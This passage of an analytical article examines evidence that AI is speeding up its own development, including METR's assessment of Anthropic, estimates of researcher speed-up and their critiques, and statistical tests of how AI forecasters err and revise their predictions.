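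The measurement was also very imprecise because METR had too few tasks that the best systems could not do. Cotra counts only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had already solved 14 of them at least once. In April, before METR published a figure for Mythos Preview, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* predicted that the error bars would be too wide to show a significant improvement over Opus 4.6. When METR added the model in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

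All three explanations fit the jump, but they imply different trends afterward. If progress really accelerated, later systems should keep improving at the faster pace. If the jump came from a single large training run, capabilities should stay at the higher level but go back to improving at the normal pace. If Anthropic was only catching up, its own trend should steepen for a while without any change at the frontier, meaning the level of the best systems from any company.

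Catching up is the least convincing explanation on METR's measure, because Anthropic's Opus 4.5 already had the longest measured time horizon in January, before Opus 4.6 more than doubled it.

Later time horizons don't clearly separate the other two. From Mythos Preview's 16 hours in early April, the seven-month trend would lead to about 36 hours by 20 November, and a doubling time of 3.6 months would lead to about 67. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a work week, about 40 hours, is closer to the slower trend, as we would expect after a one-time jump. But the 16 hours was only a minimum, METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, and GPT-6 Astra came out before the update. Any of these could reverse the comparison.

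The ECI gives more support to acceleration. In a separate assessment of Anthropic in November, METR found that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The faster period includes Mythos Preview, so one large training run could account for some of the difference. But a single jump would have to contain about a year's worth of ordinary progress to double the average pace over a year.

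The earlier period in this comparison already includes more than a year of reasoning models, so the doubling METR found would mostly be a second speed-up, on top of the one Epoch AI dated to 2024. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains more than half of the doubling.

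## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Anthropic's progress may have doubled in pace, but a steeper trend alone is not self-acceleration. Self-acceleration requires that the extra speed come from AI's own work, rather than from hiring or a better training method, and that AI's contribution grow as its capability grows. If AI systems doubled the pace of research but never helped more than that as they improved, progress on the index would follow a straight line twice as steep as the old one.

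### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, headcount and AI use. They didn't ask to try the unreleased models. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

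In METR's main analysis, scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that this interval allows only for error in each model's score. When METR varied its assumption about how hard the benchmark tasks are, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a ratio of 1.3 or 3.

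The ratio falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's older scores may be too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the older scores are too low, Anthropic's ratio of 1.9 is too high.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the extra speed, perhaps 80 percent. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old value. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer the same figure from METR's estimates.

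The 80 percent is a subjective guess, and Anthropic's staff did not share a single view. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more of them with AI. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

The slope of the AECI line is public, but readers can't check the claim that AI caused most of the change and have to rely largely on trust in METR. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, saying that the details could help other developers speed up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks too.

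Anthropic's own published estimate was lower. In the public version of its August risk report, as Brinsa notes, the company called the speed-up from AI significant but less than twofold. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

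### From twice the pace to ten times the labour

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more, perhaps tenfold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

The first step assumes that capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply all the extra speed. Suppose they used to supply a share $s$ of progress. To raise the overall pace to $p$ times its old value, they must then improve faster by a factor of

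$$m = 1+\frac{p-1}{s}.$$

If the pace of progress doubled, $m$ is 3 when algorithms accounted for half of progress and 2.5 when they accounted for two-thirds. Cotra also gives a range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because it is uncertain how large the speed-up is and how much of it is due to AI.

The second step accounts for the compute researchers need to test their ideas, which means that speeding up researchers alone speeds up discovery by a smaller factor. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally and combines them in a Cobb-Douglas formula, economists' standard way to model two inputs that both limit output. Doubling labour then multiplies the pace of discovery by only $\sqrt2$. To speed up algorithms by a factor of $m$, AI must speed up labour by a factor of $m^2$, or between 4 and 9.

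The last step assumes that ideas get harder to find. At the old pace, hiring and growing compute made up for this. At twice the pace, researchers use up the easier ideas twice as fast, while the company still hires at about the old rate. Suppose each extra year of progress doubles the labour that the next advance needs. After one such year, a ninefold speed-up would have the effect of only a 4.5-fold one, and the overall pace would fall from 2 to about 1.6 times the old one. AI's help must therefore keep growing just to hold the new pace, so Cotra raises the estimate to about 10, which she calls very uncertain.

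A tenfold speed-up in this sense means that each researcher does everything ten times faster, as if each calendar day contained ten working days. This differs from having ten times as many researchers, who would get in each other's way.

The result depends heavily on the slope ratio. The table applies the first two steps to several values, with algorithms supplying between two-thirds and half of progress:

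| Overall pace, compared with before | Pace of algorithmic progress | Labour speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.45–1.6 | 2.1–2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.6–1.8 | 2.6–3.2 |
| 1.7 | 2.05–2.4 | 4.2–5.8 |
| 2 | 2.5–3 | 6.3–9 |
| 3 | 4–5 | 16–25 |

If the true ratio is 1.3, researchers need to be only two to three times as fast, or about twice as fast if AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration. Many programmers already reported gains of that size in early 2026. The tenfold figure would no longer hold, and most of the reason to think something dramatic had happened inside Anthropic would be gone.

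The estimated speed-up in labour also depends on the model used. Kwa (2026), also at METR, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of research rises with labour to the power of 0.55. The formula has no separate step for training compute and doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find. Under it, a 3.5-fold speed-up in labour is enough to double the pace of research. Cotra infers a speed-up about three times as large from the same doubling.

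### Can researchers tell how much faster they are?

Anthropic's staff seem to confirm the tenfold figure. In informal Slack polls in October, where they voted with emoji reactions, their average estimate was that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

In a randomised METR trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. Kwa partly attributes this to inexperience with AI, which is no longer a problem at Anthropic. If Anthropic's staff overstated their speed by the same proportion, the reported 12 would become about 8. But there is no reason to expect the same proportion when the reported gain is so much larger.

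Answers also depend on what people think they are estimating. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The two can differ because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the time, and doing such a job 20 times faster adds little to research. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check.

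In a March 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff gave a median estimate that AI had multiplied their output by four. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this means Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI and have every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passed. Redwood thought this very unlikely. METR (2026) considered the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report weak evidence because of its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

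Records of code avoid the problem of self-assessment, but they can overstate productivity gains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa used the Cobb-Douglas formula to estimate the speed-up this implies, and got $\sqrt8\approx2.8$ if researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else. The result hardly depends on how easily coding and other work can substitute for each other, but it falls if AI writes longer code for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Taking 1.8 as the typical ratio, and assuming that AI helps less with the most important code, Kwa gets a speed-up of about 2. His overall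 estimate is around 2.5.

That figure is far below 10, but it applies to the spring. Between March and October, the reported speed-up tripled from 4 to 12. If staff exaggerated by the same factor both times, the true figure would also have tripled, from about 2.5 to 7 or 8. The two polls used different methods, so this is only a rough check. It makes Cotra's estimate look less strange than Kwa's would suggest, although for October both depend on the same doubtful kind of evidence.

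### A jump or a steeper line

People who doubt Cotra's conclusion mostly accept that Anthropic's scores have risen faster. They disagree with her about how to read the scores of unreleased models, what caused the rise, whether benchmarks reflect real research, and how quickly research gets harder.

Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone fit a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview with no other change of pace. That is the simplest alternative explanation, and Anthropic's newer, unreleased models rule it out because they continued the steep trend. Including them raised the estimated ratio to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document. However, nobody outside the company can test those models, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises more for the benchmarks it uses internally, which would inflate its own scores.

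A jump and a steeper slope can also occur together. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. By Cotra's first two steps, that ratio implies that researchers work about four to five times as fast. The jump may have come from an unusually large training run, since Mythos belongs to a bigger class of models than Opus, Anthropic's previous top class. METR is confident that compute did not grow faster, which counts against this explanation, but dprkay wonders whether METR meant only the change of slope.

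The timing fits poorly with the idea that Mythos Preview itself sped up research. Researchers need time to learn to use a new model well, and training its successor takes months, so any benefit should appear only after a delay. With a ten-week delay, dprkay's fitted slope is 1.69 times the old one. An immediate change of slope makes more sense if the speed-up started with the earlier Opus 4.5.

Scores for Anthropic's other models have recently risen by about 35 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. The other models are weaker, so they can't keep improving faster for long without overtaking the Mythos models. Part of their faster growth may be catch-up, as Anthropic trains them on the output of Mythos models. On a single trend line through all the models, this catch-up would look like faster progress, even though it doesn't raise the top scores.

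dprkay doesn't conclude that METR is wrong. The guess is that progress was about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. A pace that rose in this way would be better evidence of self-acceleration than one that doubled at once and then stayed put. But the error bars are wide enough that dprkay also allows for the whole pattern being noise.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different cause in a reply to the METR assessment, posted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The reply compares the companies' separate ECI trends. The 2024 speed-up, which coincided with reasoning models, appears in OpenAI's trend but not in Anthropic's. Anthropic's trend steepened only in late 2025, by about the same factor of two. Each company therefore sped up once, and the frontier did not double its pace twice. Anthropic's acceleration may simply be the gain from large-scale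 reasoning training, arriving a year later than at OpenAI.

This would explain why METR's ratio falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models, because OpenAI's had already sped up during the earlier period. It also weakens the case for a second acceleration across the whole field. The explanation is compatible with METR's view that non-AI factors mattered in late 2025. To explain October 2026 as well, though, reasoning training would have to sustain the faster pace for a full year without much help from AI. That is possible, since OpenAI's trend stayed roughly straight after its own speed-up. METR's reasons for crediting AI instead are redacted. One Anthropic researcher favoured a factor other than AI, but that factor is redacted too.

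### Real research tasks

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in a working laboratory. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often AI completes tasks from their own research. Naam compared time horizons from these data with the horizons that METR's chart implies for models with the same ECI scores. At an 80 percent success rate, the horizon implied by METR's chart was 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's.

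He also estimated that the best models on 1 September had a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. The first pair of ratios is the fairer comparison, because it matches the models. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

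The choice of 80 percent makes the internal figures look especially low. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), which uses data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI's agents complete, without human help, 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours. Their horizon at a 50 percent success rate is thus probably two or three hours, compared with 12 minutes at 80 percent. That is still far below the 40 hours METR measured for GPT-6 Astra. Success also varied widely by task, with agents managing 79 percent of checks on training runs but failing 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

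Naam answers three replies from critics, one of which is that real work includes impossible tasks, such as testing an idea that can't succeed. Such tasks could greatly shorten a model's 80 percent horizon. A model with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours, whose success falls with task length at the rate used earlier to explain METR's method ($\beta=0.6$), would complete 80 percent of eight-hour tasks. If 15 percent of tasks were impossible for anyone, its measured 80 percent horizon would drop from eight hours to about 1.6, while its 50 percent horizon would drop only from 40 hours to about 26. If more than 20 percent were impossible, it would have no 80 percent horizon at all.

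However, a fixed share of impossible tasks lowers the horizon without changing how fast it grows, so the slow growth from June to October is the harder part of Naam's case to dismiss. But that period is only four months, and researchers may have given agents more difficult work as the agents improved. OpenAI had reported in a September post that its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks.

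A second reply is that the ECI may be a poor basis for the comparison. Naam's benchmark horizons are estimates converted from one index to another, so an error in the conversion would change every ratio. A third is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic hasn't published comparable data, and Naam criticises the company for not doing so.

Even if Naam is right about the level, the pace may have doubled. If checking is quick, a researcher can give the same job to several agents and keep a result that works. Unreliable help can also improve fast. But Cotra's tenfold speed-up covers everything researchers do, and it is hard to see how agents that fail most complex coding tasks could provide it. OpenAI said in September that its overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with the growth in its code and experiments, because research has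 many other bottlenecks. People there still set priorities and judged which results to pursue.

### Whether the speed-up compounds

Cotra claims that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, with better AI speeding up researchers, who then improve AI faster still. A rough model shows how this could happen so quickly. It assumes that half of progress comes from algorithms, that researchers are now ten times as fast as they would be without AI, and that AI gave them no help a year ago. During that year, Anthropic made about as much progress as it would have made in two years at the old pace, so the labour speed-up grew about 3.2-fold for each old-pace year of progress. If that growth continues and research gets no harder, the pace of progress in the model becomes infinite after about 11 months.

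The date moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Assumption | Time until the pace becomes infinite |
|---|---|
| Researchers 10 times as fast now, no help from AI a year ago | 11 months |
| The same, but already 3 times as fast a year ago | 22 months |
| The same as the first row, but each extra year's worth of progress doubles the labour needed | 21 months |
| Slope ratio of 1.3: researchers 2.6 times as fast now, no help a year ago | 32 months |

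The model shouldn't be trusted near those dates, because no real pace becomes infinite. It does show that progress could still compound with a slope ratio of 1.3, though much more slowly. Stronger diminishing returns would stop the compounding. If each extra year's worth of progress made the next advance take four times the labour, the pace would level off at about six times the old one, because AI's help would grow no faster than the difficulty of the research.

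Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback into three links: better AI has to provide more research labour, more labour has to produce more effective research despite limited compute, and more research has to improve AI. Davidson, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, thinks METR's findings strengthen the first link considerably, because two years' worth of ordinary progress seems to have added far more labour than he expected.

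If AI did not cause the speed-up, the first link looks weaker, but the third may look stronger. Progress still sped up, so the same research effort must have produced more than before, unless hiring or compute for experiments also grew faster. So someone who doubts METR's attribution could still have some reason to expect stronger feedback once AI does more of the research. But if the gain came from a single improvement in training, it may not happen again.

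Davidson is more cautious about compute. Anthropic's progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps. The doubling doesn't test the milder possibility that compute limits the speed-up to several times today's pace. Some new algorithms may also work only in much larger models, and researchers would then have to wait for larger training runs however fast they worked.

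AI development still depends on people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although staff described early signs that it soon might. For now, AI mostly speeds up people's work, and its effect depends on how much of that work still has to wait for human judgment or for an experiment to finish.

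## How to tell which error dominates, and what AI forecasts show

People who disagree about whether AI is speeding itself up often accuse each other of bias, and we can use old forecasts to check. If people underestimate AI's steep trends but overreact to single results, as the experiments on trends and random series suggest, their forecasts should be too low on average and should also change too much after news. Detecting both errors takes more than one test, because the average error doesn't measure how people revised their forecasts.

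### Average error on a logarithmic scale

The simplest test compares each forecast $F$ with the outcome $A$ and averages the errors

$$e=\log_2\frac{F}{A}.$$

An error of −1 means the forecast was half the outcome, and an error of +1 means it was twice the outcome. With ordinary subtraction, forecasts of 50 and 200 for an outcome of 100 would give errors of −50 and +100, so the second would count for more even though both are off by a factor of two.

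A negative average doesn't prove that people damp trends, because growth may have sped up in a way nobody could have foreseen. To check this, we can run the same calculation for a forecast that just continues the earlier growth rate. In this invented example, a quantity starts at 100 and has been doubling every year.

| Year | Forecast | Constant-growth forecast | Outcome | Forecaster's error | Constant-growth error |
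|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 | 200 | 200 | −0.23 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 330 | 400 | 420 | −0.35 | −0.07 |
| 3 | 700 | 840 | 780 | −0.16 | +0.11 |
| 4 | 1,300 | 1,560 | 1,700 | −0.39 | −0.12 |
| Average | | | | −0.28 | −0.02 |

The forecasts were typically 18 percent too low, while simple doubling was almost exactly right, so the forecaster was damping the trend. If simple doubling had been just as far too low, the forecaster would have missed an acceleration instead.

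Benchmark scores can't exceed 100 percent, so the logarithm of the odds of success, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, is a better scale for comparing them than the logarithm of the score. Going from 98 to 99 percent halves the number of failures but barely changes the logarithm of the score.

### Errors that follow revisions

The economists Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko proposed the second test in 2015. It relates each forecast error to the revision that came before it:

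$$A-F_t=a+b\,(F_t-F_{t-1})+\text{noise}.$$

A positive $b$ indicates underreaction, and a negative $b$ indicates overreaction. The revision that the news justified is $1+b$ times the one people made. The constant $a$ measures any general tendency to forecast too low or too high.

Suppose someone revises a forecast of yearly growth four times:

| Revision, in percentage points | Outcome minus new forecast |
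|---|---|
| +20 | 22 |
| −20 | 38 |
| +10 | 26 |
| −10 | 34 |

These points lie exactly on a line with $a=30$ and $b=-0.4$. The forecasts are 30 points too low on average, yet the forecaster overreacts to news, raising the forecast by 20 points when the news justified only 12.

All four combinations are possible. In the earlier example of a capability that normally doubles every year, a year of 150 percent growth justified raising the forecast only from 100 to 105 percent. Four mistaken forecasters might respond like this:

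| | Underreacts to the good year | Overreacts to the good year |
|---|---|---|
| **Too low on average** | 60% → 62% | 60% → 85% |
| **Too high on average** | 140% → 142% | 140% → 165% |

If the hypothesis about people who follow AI is right, they belong in the top right cell. They would seem pessimistic to someone who looked only at their average errors, and prone to overreacting to someone who looked only at their revisions.

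The second test can also give opposite results for a group and for its members. Bordalo and colleagues applied it to 22 series of professional forecasts of the American economy. Individual forecasters overreacted in most series, while the average forecast usually underreacted. This can happen when forecasters see different news. Suppose growth rises by 10 points and only half the forecasters notice. Those who notice raise their forecasts by 15 points, which is too much, and the others don't change theirs. The average forecast rises by 7.5 points, which is too little. Medians from an AI tournament therefore can't show whether its participants overreact.

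Recording mistakes can produce a false sign of overreaction. If someone mistypes a forecast as 5 points higher than intended, this adds 5 to the revision and subtracts 5 from the forecast error, which pushes $b$ downward.

### Movement and uncertainty

Both of these tests need outcomes, which the most disputed AI forecasts don't have yet. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, found a test that works on probabilities before the outcome is known. They measure a person's uncertainty about a yes-or-no question as $p(1-p)$, which is highest at 50 percent, and movement as the sum of the squared changes in $p$. For someone who updates correctly, movement must on average equal the fall in uncertainty.

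A perfectly rational observer's movement equals the initial uncertainty only on average, as two coin tosses show. Before the first toss, the probability of two heads is 25 percent, and the uncertainty is $0.25\times0.75=\tfrac{3}{16}$. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero and stays there, for a movement of $\tfrac{1}{16}$. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50 percent and then goes to 0 or 100 percent, for a movement of $\tfrac{5}{16}$. The average is $\tfrac{3}{16}$, the same as the initial uncertainty, but half the time the observer's movement is larger.

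Now suppose someone's probability that an AI system will reach some milestone goes from 30 percent to 10, 50, 35 and 60. Movement is

$$0.2^2+0.4^2+0.15^2+0.25^2=0.285.$$

Uncertainty has meanwhile risen by 0.03, from 0.21 to 0.24. This person has changed their mind a lot and become less sure, as people who overreact tend to do.

This one path doesn't prove anything, though. A rational person who starts at 30 percent should expect a total movement of 0.21 by the time the question resolves, but some paths will far exceed that. If movement were above 4.2 more than 5 percent of the time, the average would have to be above 0.21, so by this simplest argument only a path beyond 4.2 would be clearly suspicious. Augenblick and Rabin derive tighter limits, but these are still far above 0.285. A path that moves very little can't prove anything either. Augenblick and Rabin recommend applying the test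 only to collections of paths with a total movement of at least 3.

One such collection covers more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their forecasts moved 20 percent more than the fall in their uncertainty justified, and people who revised their forecasts a lot on one question tended to do so on others. Possible causes include overreaction and base-rate neglect, in which people give too little weight to their earlier beliefs. Prices on a large sports betting market showed almost no excess movement.

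The test doesn't work on median dates, the form in which people usually report forecasts of advanced AI. Probabilities must stay between 0 and 100 percent, which gives a natural standard for what counts as a large move, but dates have no such limits. A three-year shift in the median may be very large for someone who was sure of the date to within a year and trivial for someone whose range spans fifty years.

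### Where AI forecasts have missed

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) about AI, climate technology, weapons and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that have resolved. On four AI benchmarks, experts had given the results that occurred an average probability of 24.6 percent, and superforecasters 9.7 percent. AI systems achieved a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had given this an 8.6 percent chance of happening by 2025, and superforecasters 2.3 percent.

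Forecasters in the same tournament also made large errors in the other direction. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million, so the forecasts were 5 and almost 6 doublings too high. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also stayed much more expensive than either group expected. Both kinds of error are consistent with people pulling their forecasts for fast and slow technologies towards a typical rate of growth, but the forecasters who guessed too high may simply have trusted announced projects.

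Individual forecasters in the tournament did no better than a rule that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, where such a rule is hard to beat.

Averaging over many kinds of question can hide errors in opposite directions. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined 69 resolved questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The pooled forecasts showed no bias, but they were too low for benchmarks and too high for computing power and the number of research papers. Forecasts of economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, were slightly too high, but chance could explain the difference. Some of the overestimates have little to do with AI, since the questions on computing power included supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

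The most detailed one-year comparison comes from an online survey by the AI Digest, which 421 people answered around the start of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results:

| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2–24% | 40% | 40.7% |
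| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55–72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two starting scores are ranges because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. On the log-odds scale, the median forecasts for the four benchmarks scored in percentages predicted about 80 to 90 percent of the gain that followed. The respondents were much closer than the 2022 tournament's participants, but they were forecasting only a year ahead and expected fast progress. Half thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030.

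Some forecasters who guessed too low on Cybench reasoned from how hard the tasks were and ignored the trend. Some who guessed too high on SWE-bench Verified argued that scores rise quickly once a benchmark enters the steep part of its S-curve.

Their largest underestimate was of revenue, at 0.9 doublings. The survey gave an outdated starting figure, and the correct one was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold, so even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion. They chose too low a growth rate rather than failing to compound over the year. The forecast of public concern was off by more, at 1.7 doublings too high, although many people probably just picked a small round number.

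Some older long-range forecasts also went wrong because they assumed too low a growth rate. Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computing power, but expected algorithms to improve by 30 percent a year when the actual figure was about 200 percent, according to a retrospective quoted in the LessWrong comments on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. Over five years, 30 percent a year compounds to a 3.7-fold improvement and 200 percent to a 243-fold one, so calculating the compounding correctly would not have fixed the error.

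Newer expert forecasts have again mostly been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel questions the same experts repeatedly. In the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming benchmark, to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The S-curve that placed the inflection point of time horizons in June 2025 also forecast too little progress.

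Progress in mathematics surprised people even more. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem in about 2054. A year later, the LEAP experts were more optimistic. Their median forecast was a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or help substantially, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of these problems, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. That was far earlier than the 2054 estimate, but we can't score the LEAP median the same way without knowing how much of the 60 percent the experts gave to the first two years.

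In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) includes his own forecasts as a LEAP panellist. He gave AI only a 7 percent chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027. He also expected 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but the best score reached 94 percent that September. He says that in early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between it and the older, slower trend. This hedge was reasonable at the time, but it produced forecasts that were too low. Forecasting halfway between the trends matches the weighted average from the trend experiments, with a weight of about one half.

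Public predictions by prominent people look very different. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades four of five settled predictions as misses, including the predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so four out of five isn't a meaningful error rate. Todd thinks company leaders have been only a little too optimistic, because what they promised in six months usually took six to eighteen, but eighteen months is three times as long as they promised.

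Many of these failed predictions were about adoption, which depends on more than an AI system's ability. For example, radiologists can stay employed after a model learns to read scans. Revenue is an exception among the real-world measures, because forecasts of it were still too low. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July.

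### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

Most of these records contain one forecast per question, so they can't show how people react to news. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has publicly revised its views for long enough that we can follow the changes. In April 2025, several of its members published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027 and becomes superintelligent.

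The group considered 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were later because progress could be delayed by decades and sped up by only a few years. Readers often took 2027 as the central forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests treating the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed. Daniel Kokotajlo's median had just slipped from 2027 to 2028. Some newspapers later compared 2027, the earlier most likely year, with a new median, which made the postponement look larger than it was.

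The table gives the median forecast dates of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland, mainly from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would value more than all its human software engineers.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI | Kokotajlo, automated coder | Lifland, automated coder |
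|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – | – |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 | – | – |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | – | – |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | – | – | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The postponements of 2025 had several causes. The group corrected errors in its model, built a new one, and took account of evidence that AI was helping programmers less than it had thought. Progress was also slower than in the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that it was at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. For example, SWE-bench Verified scores reached 85 percent by mid-2025 in the scenario, but the best actual score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario,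 at about $20 billion a year.

The dates then moved the other way. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cited METR's faster trend in time horizons and the impressive performance of Claude Opus 4.6. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. It also clarified that its dates assumed development would go as fast as technically possible. Some earlier forecasts may have allowed for a deliberate slowdown, so part of the August change could come from the new assumption.

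In November, METR's assessment of Anthropic led to a larger revision. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was now speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which put it five months ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up at least that large by November 2026. All of the group's forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. By this they meant that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50 percent chance before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance of AGI before 2028.

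### Learning or overreaction?

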